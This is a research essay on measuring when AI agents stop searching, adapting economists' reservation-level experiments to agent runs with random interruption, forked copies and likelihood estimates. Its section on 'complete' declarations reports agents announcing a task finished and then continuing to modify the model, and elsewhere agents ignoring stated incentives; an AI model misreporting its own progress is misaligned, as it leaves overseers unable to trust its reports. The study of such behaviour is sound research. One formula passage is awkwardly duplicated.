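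Finally, some runs end at low confidence because the model never finds a convincing answer. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, observed that correct traces often reach high confidence early, while incorrect ones tend to be long and unproductive. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes software with an upper threshold for stopping when the model is confident and a lower one for abandoning problems the model seems unable to solve. A model might also give up on its own, and reasoning, unlike a list of sums, has no natural end that would make this visible. A researcher who counts every low-confidence stop as "good enough" will therefore estimate the model's stopping threshold too low.

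## Making the interim choice count through random interruption

A model made to answer halfway through its reasoning will give an answer, but it had no incentive to keep a good one ready before then. The students who chose among sums had that incentive because their current selection could count at any moment.

### Why the economists paid for a random moment

Suppose students earn only the value of their final selection. A student who has selected a $4 sum and then finds one worth $9 can keep looking and select the $9 sum at the end. The record would show that the student kept searching with $4, although the student had $9 available. A researcher who relied on the record would miss the most useful evidence about the student's threshold.

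Recording the selection at a random moment makes this delay expensive. As Caplin and Dean explain, it is in students' interest to select whatever they currently think is best, because that selection might become their choice. The researchers drew the moment from a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5. If the distribution covers the full 120 seconds, the moment has about a 20% chance of falling between seconds 20 and 30. In a round that counts for payment, leaving the $4 sum selected for those ten seconds costs $1 on average. The same delay between seconds 80 and 90 costs only about 7 cents, so the incentive to keep the selection up to date was much weaker late in a round.

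Caplin and colleagues also ran the experiment with ordinary payment. 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and earned money only for their final selections. They still selected sums along the way, perhaps because it helped them remember good ones. They switched to a lower-value sum in 8% of rounds, compared with 10% under random-time payment.

Random-time payment therefore did not make the switches more consistent, but it gives researchers better grounds for treating each selection as the student's best option at that moment, and not just as a bookmark.

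### The price of a random moment

The random moment also reduces the value of continuing to search. After 60 seconds, the computer has probably already recorded the student's choice, in which case anything the student finds later is worth nothing. The student doesn't know whether this has happened, but can take the probability into account.

Caplin and colleagues include this probability in a model of optimal search. Each period of search has a mental cost k and reveals an option's value with probability q, so revealing one option costs k/q on average. J(t) is the probability that search from time t on still affects the outcome. The best reservation level R at time t is the one at which

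∫ (z − R) dF(z), over all values z above R, = k/(qJ(t)).

Under ordinary payment, J is always 1, and the formula is the standard one given earlier, with k/q as the cost of a look. Under random-time payment, J falls during the round, so the expected gain on the left side must be larger to justify more search, and R falls.

The students' values were exponential with a mean of about $4. Ignoring the maximum, an option exceeds R with probability e^(−R/4), and those that do exceed it by $4 on average. The formula becomes 4e^(−R/4) = k/(qJ), which gives

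R = 4 ln(4qJ/k).

Suppose a student values the effort of revealing one option at 40 cents, so k/q = 0.4. The best level is then 4 ln 10 = $9.21 when J = 1 and 4 ln 5 = $6.44 when J = 0.5. The table applies the same cost to the recording moments in the experiment, again assuming the distribution covers all 120 seconds.

| Seconds into the round | Chance that the recording moment is still to come | Best reservation level |
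|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $9.21 |
| 20 | 74% | $7.99 |
| 30 | 53% | $6.70 |
| 40 | 35% | $5.02 |
| 60 | 11% | $0.36 |

After a minute, a student with this cost should accept almost anything. The 40 cents is an illustration, because nobody measured the students' effort. But whatever the cost, with exponential values the best level falls by 4 ln 2, or $2.77, whenever J halves, as long as it stays above zero.

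### What the students did

Caplin and colleagues tested for a falling threshold by comparing a student's decisions with each other. Suppose a student stops with x in one round and continues with y in another. Under a fixed threshold, x should be worth more than y. Under a falling threshold, this has to hold only if the student stopped with x earlier in the round than they continued with y. For example, a student whose threshold falls from $10 to $7 might continue with $9 after 10 seconds and stop with $8 after 50 seconds.

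The students violated 24% of the comparisons implied by a fixed threshold and 32% of those implied by a declining one. A declining threshold implies only some of the comparisons that a fixed one does, so the rest must have a violation rate below 24%. If thresholds had declined, that rate should have been higher, because a declining threshold allows those violations.

The students may still have been slightly less demanding throughout the round. The next table compares the estimated reservation levels. The levels for random-time payment differ a little from those given earlier because the researchers used a different selection of students for this comparison.

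| Options | Operations per sum | Ordinary payment | Random-time payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $10.05 | $10.17 |
| 20 | 3 | $11.73 | $11.22 |
| 40 | 3 | $16.38 | $15.15 |
| 10 | 7 | $8.41 | $6.34 |
| 20 | 7 | $8.39 | $8.92 |
| 40 | 7 | $10.39 | $10.07 |

The level was higher under ordinary payment in four of the six types of set, and 58 cents higher on average. The difference is in the direction the model predicts but quite small. According to the formula, a student deciding 30 seconds into a round should have had a level about $2.50 lower than under ordinary payment.

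Final choices were also worse under random-time payment. Averaged over the six types of set, students missed the best option 33.7% of the time with ordinary payment and no time limit, and 43.6% of the time with random-time payment. To separate the effect of the two-minute limit, Caplin and colleagues had 29 other students choose with ordinary payment and that limit. These students missed the best option 39.5% of the time. The limit therefore seems to account for a little over half of the difference, and the random moment for most of the rest. This split is approximate because each version used different students.

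### A fixed threshold can also be the best policy

The students kept a fixed threshold where a declining one would have been better, so Caplin and colleagues suggest that they were following a rule of thumb, as Simon had proposed. A fixed threshold under ordinary payment would not support this conclusion, because the model's best policy is also a fixed threshold when J stays at 1 and the cost of search is constant.

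Likewise, an AI agent whose record shows a constant reservation level may be following a habit from training or may have worked out the best level for the task. One way to tell these apart is to change the cost of each measurement, as suggested for the menu of server configurations.

Changing J also changes the best level. With measurements that cost 2 points each, the formula for that menu is (100 − R)²/200 = 2/J, so the best level is 80 when J = 1 and about 72 when J = 0.5. To set J at 0.5, the researcher could tell the agent that a hidden coin toss after its first measurement decides whether its current selection is final. Later measurements would still cost 2 points each but would have only an even chance of affecting the result.

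The researcher doesn't need to know how costly the agent finds its own effort, as long as that cost is constant. If an optimizing agent has a level of R₁ when J = 1, its level at any other J should be

100 − (100 − R₁)/√J.

An agent that normally stops at 70, for example, should stop at about 58 when J = 0.5. If it still stops at 70, it is probably following a rule of thumb or ignoring the coin toss.

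### Copying the run without telling the agent

A researcher can get a software agent's provisional choice without interrupting the original run by copying the run at some step, telling the copy to stop and submit its answer, and letting the original continue. The original never receives that instruction, so J stays at 1 and the agent's incentive to search does not change.

Zhang and colleagues used this method with their question-answering agents. After each search result, they asked a scratch copy of the conversation a one-word question about the result's usefulness. They asked other copies how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered at once. They also replayed the same history and made the agent answer immediately, to compare its estimates with what happened.

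The copies showed that an agent may have a usable answer without giving it. After five useless results in a row, the three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they had to answer at once, but at most 7% if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering. A copy can therefore show what an agent would answer and how good it expects that answer to be, but the agent's decision to stop may depend on something else.

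The moment of copying does not have to be random, because an agent cannot prepare for a question it doesn't know about. The economists needed a random moment because students who knew when it would come could have left their selections out of date until then. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts off reasoning at fixed points, every 100 tokens on planning tasks, and asks for the best answer from the work so far. *JET* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about code and has to answer several times after every step. Repeated answers would be useful in a threshold test too. If eight copies made at the same step name three different versions, the agent doesn't yet have a single provisional choice.

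The logging proxy that Cim and colleagues used would be a convenient place to make the copies, since it already holds each request while the agent waits. The question could read:

> Stop work now. Name the saved version you would submit if you could do nothing more. Do not edit, test or compare anything first. If there is no version you would submit, reply "none".

The last sentence matters early in a run. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) similarly lets research agents reply that they have no candidate, so that they don't invent one when they have found little evidence. As with any forced answer, the copy may do new work before it replies, so the researcher should turn off the copy's tools and check the length of its reply.

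A copy of the conversation and files is enough if the agent only has to name a version. If the agent has to run programs or finish an edit, the copy must include the rest of its environment. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes copying an interactive tool's live session, because restoring the tool from saved files means restarting it, which takes time and memory. Remote services are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that records how to undo each remote change, so it can return the whole environment to an earlier state.

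A researcher can also rebuild the state after the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, started a fresh container, repeated the agent's commands in order, and compared the output and the changed files with the record after every step. They discarded any run with a mismatch and could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. The others failed because their output included values that changed each time. Such values could be a serious problem for tasks about program speed, where every test prints a new timing, although the comparison ignored values recognizable as durations.

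Shen and colleagues then let the agent continue many times from the same point, with nothing added to its messages, and measured how often it succeeded. A researcher could combine this with the question above by having some copies hand in their answer at once and letting others continue. Comparing the two groups would show how much the agent stood to gain from more work when it decided to stop.

### Announcing a random collection

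The alternative is closer to the students' experiment. The researcher tells the agent at the start that the harness may collect its work at any moment, and gives it a place to keep the version it wants graded. The record then shows which version the agent kept ready at each step, and the agent has a reason to keep that version up to date.

The researcher has to decide whether collecting the choice ends the run. The students kept working without knowing whether their choice had already been collected, which is why J fell. Suppose an agent faces the students' values and costs, with a 5% chance of collection at each step. If it isn't told when its choice is collected, the chance that its work still matters falls to 49% after 14 steps, and its best level drops from $9.21 to $6.34.

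If the collection ends the run, it can't have happened yet while the agent is still working. The next step therefore always has a 95% chance of finishing, and the best level is 4 ln 9.5 = $9.01 throughout. This version is better for finding a fixed threshold because the best policy doesn't change during the run and is almost the same as without an interruption.

Random interruption ends many runs before the agent chooses to stop. These runs show where the agent continued but not where it would have stopped. A 5% chance of interruption at each step would suit the menu of configurations, where the agent needs only about five measurements, but fewer than 1% of 100-step engineering runs would last until the agent chose to stop. With a 0.5% chance, about 61% would, though the agent would also have less reason to keep its best version ready.

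For an engineering task, the instructions could read:

> Keep the version you would want graded in the folder "current_choice". After each step, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the run will end without warning. You may also end the run at any time by submitting. In either case, we will grade the version in that folder. You do not have to use all the time or steps available.

A control group should get the same folder and instructions but no random ending. Any difference between the groups would then come from the possibility of interruption, not from having to maintain a folder.

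Telling the agent that it may be interrupted may change how it works. It may save a crude version first, avoid risky edits or submit early. Reminders during the run could be especially disruptive. When Wu and colleagues told models partway through their reasoning to answer faster, some abandoned their reasoning almost immediately on hard problems, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A warning at the start is milder, so the researcher should give it then and not repeat it.

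| | Unannounced copy | Announced collection |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What the agent would hand in if asked | What the agent keeps ready |
| Reason to keep a good option ready | None | The chance of collection |
| Effect on the best stopping level | None | Lowers it, slightly if collection ends the run |
| Main disturbance | The copy may do new work before it answers | The agent may save more often, take fewer risks or stop earlier |
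| Main technical problem | Copying the agent's environment | Many runs may end too soon |

The copy is better for learning where an agent normally stops, because it does not affect the run. The announced collection is more useful for testing whether the agent adjusts its threshold when further work is less likely to count.

### An instruction takes the place of payment

An agent that leaves a poor version in the folder loses nothing comparable to the money a student could lose by leaving a poor sum selected. The announcement therefore works only if the agent understands the instruction and acts on it. If the folder is outdated, the agent may have ignored the instruction rather than preferred the older version.

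Agents do not reliably act on stated incentives. Zhang and colleagues told their agents that a correct answer was worth 1 and that each search subtracted 0.05. The three smallest models did no better with this penalty than without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence. When the prompt instead told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row, they followed the rule only partly or not at all.

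Rewarding a model's interim answers during training resembles paying a person for them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, cut off a model's reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and rewarded it for a correct answer at each point. If the four points have equal weight, a model that finds the right answer after 3,000 tokens and keeps it receives three-quarters of the reward, while one that finds it after 7,000 receives one quarter. Both would receive the full reward if only the final answer counted.

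In one comparison, a model rewarded at several points reasoned for clearly less time than one rewarded only at the end. A lower stopping threshold could explain this, but so could finding correct answers sooner. The training also doesn't teach a model to keep a written answer ready, because the software prompts the model for one at each cutoff.

### Checking that the best option is ready

The economists relied partly on a survey to check this, but a researcher can test an agent directly.

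1. **Ask before the run.** On a copy, describe an example in which the run ends after step 10, and ask which version the researcher would grade. An agent that answers wrongly has not understood the rule.
2. **Ask during the run.** Make unannounced copies at several steps, and compare the version each copy names with the one in the folder. Frequent mismatches mean that the folder is not a good record of provisional choices.
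3. **Measure the delay.** Count the steps between a test in which a new version scores best and the moment the agent puts that version in the folder. Some delay is reasonable if the agent is still checking for errors.
4. **Compare the folder with the best version so far.** *Beyond Final Scores* does this at the end of a run. Seven models had instructions to commit their work after each iteration, and their final scores averaged between 80.4% and 98.8% of the highest score they had reached. A threshold test needs the same comparison at random moments, with new test cases so that lucky scores don't make the agent look careless.
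5. **Vary the chance of collection.** If the folder is just as out of date with a 5% chance of collection as with none, the announcement is not giving the agent a reason to update it.

The checks should use development scores, because the agent could not see the hidden ones when it updated the folder.

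## Estimating the reservation level from the record

In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) reduces the test of a reservation rule to two questions: whether switches go upward, and whether one value separates stopping from going on. To answer them, a researcher checks the direction of each switch, codes each decision node as "went on" or "stopped", fits a threshold to the nodes, and measures how well it fits.

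### Checking that switches go upward

As with the students, agents that rarely switch can score well on the Houtman–Maks index by luck. An agent that chooses between two versions at random moves upward half the time. If all values differ, random sequences with one, two and three switches have average indexes of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.60. An index of 0.8 means very little for runs with one switch and somewhat more for runs with three.

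Some downward switches are only measurement noise. In *CompressionBench*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents eight hours to compress a language model to fit a storage limit. The agents could score a candidate at any time, on a scale where 10 means the compressed model predicts text as well as the original. In one analysis, the researchers treated scores within 0.002 of a run's best as equal to it. A researcher could set a similar tolerance by scoring the same version several times.

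An agent may also learn that it misjudged a version. The agents in *CompressionBench* often compared candidates with local tests before scoring the complete model, and the complete score reversed 17 of 79 such rankings. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 1.7 hours on a new way of storing part of the model. The new design did better than the old one on the local test but worse on the complete score, so Opus restored the old one.

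If Opus would have submitted the new design in between, its record is x; y; x. One of the two switches goes downward if the researcher uses the complete scores throughout, but both go upward by the estimates Opus had at the time. As with thresholds, the agent's own estimates are the right values to use, but they make the check easier to pass, so the researcher should report how many switches depend on a revised value.

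### Coding the decision nodes

Caplin and colleagues treated every selection as a decision node. They coded the node as "went on" if the student later switched to another option. They coded a final selection as "stopped" only if the student had pressed the submit button and had not already selected the best option in the set.

In the first menu of server configurations described earlier, the agent measured 34, 61, 47 and 83 and selected all but the 47. The economists' method gives three nodes, because the agent continued at 34 and 61 and stopped at 83. The log of measurements gives four, because the agent continued twice while it held 61, once before it measured the 47 and once after.

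### Fitting the threshold

Caplin and colleagues assumed that the reservation level R varies a little from one decision to the next. At each node, the searcher stops if the value v is at least R + ε, where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of stopping is then

P(stop at v) = Φ(v − R),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A searcher stops half the time at R, 84% of the time one unit above it and 98% of the time two units above it.

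The estimate is the value of R that makes the observed decisions most likely, which means the one that maximizes

The probability that the searcher stops at a node is modeled as Φ(v − R), where v is the value of the provisional choice at that node, R is the reservation level, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The estimate of R is the value that maximizes the log-likelihood of the record, which is the sum of ln Φ(v − R) over the nodes where the searcher stopped plus the sum of ln [1 − Φ(v − R)] over the nodes where it went on.

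Caplin and colleagues point out that the random term has two possible interpretations. Students may have known each option's value but had only a rough idea of their reservation level, or they may have had a definite level but misjudged the values. The estimate is the same either way.

Here is an invented example, with seven runs by one agent on one task that it can score from 0 to 100.

| Decision | Values held |
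|---|---|
| Went on | 35, 42, 48, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70 |
| Stopped | 52, 66, 69, 71, 73, 75, 78 |

A threshold of 65 fits 13 of the 15 nodes (0.87). The exceptions are the 70, where the agent continued, and the 52, where it stopped. Any threshold above 64 and up to 66 fits equally well, and no other threshold fits as many nodes.

The formula gives a different estimate, about 62.2, which fits only 12 nodes. With the noise fixed at 1 point, an agent with a level of 65 would almost never stop at 52, which is 13 standard deviations below that level. Lowering the level makes the stop at 52 less improbable, although the agent's decision to continue at 64 then becomes an exception too.

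### Estimating the noise as well

Fixing the noise at 1 is a stronger assumption than it seems, because its meaning depends on the units. It meant one dollar for the students, but it means one point out of 100 for the invented agent. If the researcher recorded the same scores on a scale from 0 to 10, the noise would be ten times as large relative to the scores, and the estimate would be 6.33 instead of 6.22.

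A researcher can avoid this by estimating the standard deviation, σ, along with the level:

P(stop at v) = Φ((v − R)/σ).

In the example, this gives a level of about 63.3 and a σ of about 10.5. The agent would stop 14% of the time at 52 and 74% of the time at 70, so neither exception is very surprising.

Estimating the noise instead of fixing it at 1 has its largest effect on precision. The standard error of the level rises from about 0.6 points to about 4, so 15 nodes show only that the level is probably between the mid-50s and the low 70s. The standard errors of the students' levels, 10 to 23 cents, also depend on assuming that the noise was exactly one dollar.

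The estimate of σ also shows how sharply the agent switches from continuing to stopping. If σ is small, the switch happens within a narrow range of values, as it should if the agent has a definite standard. With a large σ, the agent becomes more likely to stop only gradually as the value rises.

Sometimes every value at which the agent continued is lower than every value at which it stopped. The likelihood then keeps rising as σ shrinks toward zero, and any threshold between the highest value at which it continued and the lowest at which it stopped fits the record perfectly. The researcher should report that range instead of a single number.

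In *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021) estimated the noise separately for each participant. Participants opened boxes that each held between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. They paid between 1 and 50 gems to open a box, depending on the round, and could take the gems from any box they had opened. Each participant played 80 rounds with 35 boxes available, and the researchers analyzed 46 participants in each of two experiments.

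Bhatia and colleagues also tested trembles, which are wrong decisions that a person makes at a fixed rate no matter how far the value is from the threshold. Normal noise fit better than trembles in all six models of how people set their thresholds. Caplin and colleagues had rejected trembles as implausible for the students, since large errors should be rarer than small ones.

Trembles are worth reconsidering for AI agents because an agent might submit by accident after misreading a test result, and this could happen at any value. Choosing the threshold that fits the most nodes, as in the count that gave 65, is the same as assuming trembles. When the count and the formula disagree, the researcher should read the trajectory around the exceptions. If the agent stopped at 52 because it mistook a crash for a finished run, that node is not evidence of its reservation level.

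Averaging the values at which an agent stopped is a poor substitute for either method. Someone in the box experiment who has a threshold of 700 and makes no errors accepts about 850 gems on average, because they accept any value from 700 to 999. Errors lower the average. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues with a threshold of 900 and a tremble rate of 25%, about 73% of stops would be below the threshold, because values below 900 are so much more common.

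### Measuring the fit

The fit of 0.87 in the invented example is easier to interpret next to a benchmark. The 50% benchmark that Caplin and colleagues used is too low when one decision is more common than the other. If an agent continues nine times for every time it stops, always predicting that it will continue is right 90% of the time.

Nodes that almost any threshold would predict correctly also inflate the fit. Most runs begin with an empty file or a weak starting solution, and almost any threshold correctly predicts that the agent will continue from there. If the invented record included 20 more nodes at a score of 0, the fit would rise from 13 of 15 (0.87) to 33 of 35 (0.94) without any new evidence about the threshold.

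Reporting accuracy separately for continuing and stopping reveals both problems. In the example, the threshold of 65 correctly predicts 7 of the 8 decisions to continue and 6 of the 7 decisions to stop. Bhatia and colleagues reported predicted probabilities in a similar way. In their first experiment, the best model gave an average stopping probability of 80% at the nodes where people stopped and 8% at those where they continued.

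The researcher should also estimate the threshold from some runs and measure its fit on others, because a threshold chosen to fit 15 nodes will usually fit those nodes better than new ones.

### How a fixed number of looks can resemble a threshold

Even a good fit can be an artefact of how the researcher codes the agent's choices. An agent that always examines six options, whatever their values, and then submits the best has no reservation level. But if the researcher records "went on" only when the agent later switches to a better option, the record will seem to show one.

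Suppose the values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent has five options left to examine. It will examine all five in any case. An option worth v remains the best if all five are worth less, which has probability v⁵.

| Value held | Chance that none of the next five options is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

In the record, the agent will therefore appear to have stopped at 0.9 in 59% of cases but at 0.5 in only 3%, even though it made the same decision each time. The percentages differ because a higher value is harder to beat.

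For an agent that always examines six options, a threshold of about 0.78 would fit 81% of the nodes in a long record of selections, even though the agent uses no threshold. The fits for the students ranged from 78% to 90%, so a fit in this range does not by itself show that a searcher has a threshold.

The economists partly corrected for this by dropping final choices that were the best in the set, which removed students who had examined every option and had nothing left to find. But a student who always examined six options out of ten, in random order, would end with the best of the ten 60% of the time. The other 40% of that student's rounds would stay in the data as stops, even though value played no part in the decision to stop.

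The remedy fails completely when nobody knows the best option, as in most engineering tasks. Dropping runs that ended with the best version found in any run instead would remove the stops at the highest values. It would also keep runs in which an agent tried five more ideas, failed to improve a weaker version and then submitted it.

A better remedy for agents is to use their actions to identify when they continued searching. If an agent holds a version worth 0.9 and tries five alternatives that all turn out worse, the researcher should record five decisions to continue searching at 0.9. The log shows these attempts whether or not they succeeded. Bhatia and colleagues could do the same with people because they saw every box a participant opened.

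With this coding, the agent that always examines six options continues five times and stops once in every run. In a long record, no threshold would fit more than five-sixths of its nodes, and predicting that it never stops would also fit five-sixths.

The best value an agent has found tends to rise with the number of options it has examined, so even an agent that always examines six options holds better options when it stops than when it continues. The researcher should therefore compare nodes at which the agent has examined the same number of options. After examining three, an agent with a reservation level is more likely to stop if it holds a good option, while an agent that always examines six continues regardless. Dean makes the same distinction in his lecture on web browsing, noting that if people decide in advance how many options to examine, the value they see does not predict whether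 they continue.

Dean predicts that a satisficer chooses the last option examined, which provides another check. Someone who examines a fixed number of options, N, in random order and takes the best would choose the last one 1/N of the time. In the first box experiment, people opened 3.9 boxes on average, so under this rule they would have chosen the last box opened in about 25% of rounds. They chose it in 86%, which is strong evidence against the rule.

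This check is weaker when people examine few options. De los Santos and colleagues found that 62% of book buyers who visited more than one store on the day of purchase bought from the last one. If buyers followed a fixed plan to visit two stores, the expected share would be 50%. As the bike-rental run showed, the check is also unreliable for code, because an agent usually builds each version on earlier ones.

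### Deciding which actions count as search

Action logs solve the problem only if the researcher can tell which actions are search. This is easy with the menu of configurations, because each measurement reveals a new option. It is harder in programming, where an agent may spend many steps on a version it has already finished.

Cim and colleagues found that, in successful repairs from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder took a median of 16 steps after its first correct patch, and Laguna-XS.2 took 57. Most of these steps were checks or reading. If the researcher coded every step as a decision to go on, a typical Qwen3-Coder run would add 16 such decisions at its final value and only one decision to stop.

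A much smaller number would ruin the estimate in the invented example. Suppose the agent spent eight steps testing the version worth 78 before submitting it, and the researcher coded each step as "went on". The threshold of 65 would then fit only 13 of 23 nodes, or 0.57. The best-fitting threshold would be above 78, higher than any value at which the agent stopped.

Testing a finished version should therefore not count as search. The researcher can treat all the testing of a version as one evaluation and place the decision node at its end, using the agent's estimate of the version's value at that point. If an agent values a version at 75, finds a bug that lowers its estimate to 60, and then begins a new version, the researcher would record a decision to continue searching at a value of 60.

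An attempt at a new version should count even if it fails, because even an edit that the agent abandons after ten minutes shows that it was looking for something better. Counting only attempts that produced a working or better program would bring back the artefact from the fixed number of looks. Removing temporary files, which Cim and colleagues classify as wrapping up, should not count because it doesn't show that the agent was looking for a better version.

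An agent's purpose in reading code is often unclear. If it opens three files and then submits, it may have been looking for another improvement or reviewing its work. Its reasoning may show which. If not, the researcher should estimate the level twice, once counting these steps as search and once not. If the two estimates differ greatly, the record is not enough to estimate the level precisely.

The researcher should write these rules before seeing the values. Otherwise, they would be tempted to call an activity "testing" when the agent held a high value and "search" when it held a low one.

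### Runs cut off by a limit

A run that reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time ends without the agent deciding to stop. The economists dropped such rounds, but this also discarded the earlier decisions in them.

Dropping runs that reach the limit can bias the estimate, because agents with high thresholds are more likely to reach it. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 100 and the agent can examine ten options. It fails to find a satisfactory option in 0.6% of runs with a threshold of 60 and in 35% of runs with a threshold of 90. If the agent's threshold varies between runs, discarding the unfinished ones removes mostly those with high thresholds, and the estimate will be too low.

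With an action log, the researcher can keep runs cut off by the limit and leave out only the decisions that are unknown. The agent's earlier decisions to continue remain valid. If it had already begun another version when the limit arrived, it had also chosen to continue at the last value it held. If it was testing its current version, its next choice is unknown, so the researcher should leave out that node. The same treatment works for runs that end with a random collection.

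The researcher therefore needs to record why each run ended. Cim and colleagues allowed Qwen3-Coder 100 steps and Laguna-XS.2 250, and the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also differed. Without a record of why runs ended, a difference in the models' limits could look like a difference in their standards.

### Pooling agents with different thresholds

Fifteen nodes are too few for a precise estimate, so a researcher will want to combine runs. But combining runs from agents with different thresholds can produce an estimate that matches none of them. Suppose one agent always stops at 50 or above and another at 80 or above, and each makes equally many decisions at every value from 0 to 100. They disagree only between 50 and 80, so any single threshold in that range fits 85% of their combined decisions. The researcher might report a noisy threshold of 65,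 although each agent follows its own threshold perfectly.

People often differ in this way. In the box experiments, some participants averaged only 0.31 boxes opened per round, while others averaged as many as 7.87. Some of the noise in the students' data may also reflect differences between students.

People also changed their thresholds with the cost of search. Bhatia and colleagues tested a model in which each person keeps the same threshold at every cost, and it was the best model for only 7% of participants in one experiment and 2% in the other. A researcher who fits one threshold to an agent's runs across different penalties, prompts or tasks could make the same mistake.

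The safest approach is to estimate a level for each combination of model, task and instructions, and combine levels only if they are similar. Estimating a separate level for every run would not test for a threshold, because a single run like the bike-rental one always fits some threshold. The test requires checking whether one level can explain several runs.

Nodes from the same run are also related. An agent that is unusually demanding in one run may continue ten times before it stops, and the formula would count these as ten independent observations. To get a realistic margin of error, the researcher can repeatedly draw whole runs at random from the data, with replacement, and redo the estimate each time. The spread of the estimates then reflects differences between runs.

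### When "complete" is not the end

An agent's announcement that it has finished does not reliably mark where it stopped, because many agents continue working afterwards. Zhong and colleagues ran six agents on six compression tasks each. In 17 of the 36 runs, the agent declared the task complete and then changed the compressed model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Kimi K3.1 did this in five of its six runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 in four each, GLM 5.3 and MiniMax M3.1 in two each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Kimi also tended to make its first declaration earlier than the other agents, so treating that declaration as the stop would make Kimi seem to settle for less than it did.

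A declaration should count as a stop only if no further search follows. If the agent later tries another version, it continued searching at the value it held when it made the declaration. The last change to the weights doesn't reliably mark the stopping point either, because the agent may have tried and rejected other designs after it.

Neither marker would reveal a reservation level in *CompressionBench*, because Zhong and colleagues told the agents to keep working until the eight hours were up. An agent that resumed after declaring the task complete may have been trying to get a better model, or it may have been following the instruction because it had time left. To treat the final decision as a stop, a researcher would have to rerun the tasks and tell the agents they may finish early.

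## Telling a reservation level from a budget, a deadline or a final check

An agent can stop soon after reaching a good score for reasons unrelated to the score. It may have produced as much text as it usually does, or recently passed a final round of tests. The table shows what each of five stopping rules predicts.

| Stopping rule | If a run reaches a high value early | If the stated limit doubles | Value when the agent stops |
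|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation level | Stops soon afterwards | No change, unless the old limit was cutting runs short | Higher than every value at which it went on |
| Reservation time or token budget | Works on until it has used its usual amount | No change | Any value |
| Share of the stated limit | Works on until it has used its usual share | Works about twice as long | Any value, usually higher under the longer limit |
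| No further improvement | Works on until several attempts in a row fail | No change | Any value, after attempts that brought no gain |
| Closing check that passes | Stops once a check passes | No change | Any value that passes the check |

The first row assumes that the reservation level stays fixed during a run, as in the standard search model in *BEACON*. An agent may also combine rules, for example by stopping at a satisfactory version or after a certain amount of work, whichever comes first.

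### Why early successes are the most informative runs

Versions tend to improve during a run, so high values usually come late. Suppose an agent ignores value and stops at 10% of its decisions in the first hour and 60% of those in the second.

| | High-value decisions | Stops | Low-value decisions | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Second hour | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Both hours | 50 | 25 | 50 | 10 |

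Over the two hours combined, the agent stopped at 50% of the high-value decisions and 20% of the low-value ones. A researcher who ignored time would conclude that value affected stopping, although the agent stopped at the same rate for both kinds of decision within each hour.

Runs that reach a high value early, or still hold a low value late, can help distinguish an agent with a reservation level from one that stops based on time. With a reservation level, the agent stops when it finds a high value early and continues if it still holds a low value late. An agent that stops based on time does the opposite. The students who chose among sums behaved as a reservation level predicts, since those who found a valuable sum immediately stopped quickly.

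A researcher can combine comparisons from different moments into one number. At time t, let nₜ and mₜ be the numbers of decisions made while holding a high and a low value, and let pₜ and qₜ be the shares of those decisions at which the agent stopped. Then

Δ = Σ wₜ(pₜ − qₜ) / Σ wₜ, with wₜ = nₜmₜ/(nₜ + mₜ).

Here Δ is 0, while the comparison that ignores time gives 0.30. A reservation level should make Δ clearly positive.

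### Whether agents act on their own judgments

Zhang and colleagues used a measure of this kind to test whether question-answering agents stop because their search tool keeps returning useless results. Each agent had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs about other questions.

The test compared agents that had judged every result so far useless with agents at the same step that had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If agents stop because useless results pile up, the first group should answer more often and Δ should be positive. If they stop only because of elapsed time or the deadline, Δ should be zero.

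Zhang and colleagues first planned to compare how often agents answered after four or five failed results with how often they did after one or two. That simpler measure would have been misleading, because a simulated agent that chose when to answer by time alone scored as high as 0.5 on it. Qwen3-32B scored 0.32 when the prompt stated its budget, but its time-matched Δ was 0.00.

The agents recognized 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results as useless but rarely acted on this. Without help, the four open-weight models had a Δ between −0.11 and −0.02. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered only one question at that point, although it was right on 114 of 284 when the researchers forced it to answer.

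Δ remained negative for the three smaller models even when the agents were shown a running count of their useless results. Stating the budget made these models wait for the deadline. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, as its stops partly followed the evidence. In a similar comparison based on when the tool began to fail, its difference was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18).

This is good evidence that most of these agents did not give up because a tool kept failing. It is less informative about a reservation level, which concerns when an agent accepts an answer. The slightly negative values weakly support one, because agents were more likely to answer if they had seen something useful and so probably had a better answer available. But the study did not compare how good their provisional answers were, so a researcher can't tell whether the agents became willing to answer once an answer reached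 a certain level.

### Sessions without a stated limit

Huang and Xiao provide a much larger record of agents that had to decide for themselves when to finish. The agents wrote game-playing programs and knew of no budget or deadline. Some sessions had an unannounced external time limit, and the researchers excluded the sessions it ended when they studied natural stops. They catalogued how 1,110 sessions in 19 games ended.

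They call a session saturated once the agent has seen a result indicating that it has solved the task. In the roguelike, the agent must clear at least 95% of the games in one of its own tests. In StarCraft II, it must win full games in a row. By this definition, 91% of the roguelike sessions never became saturated.

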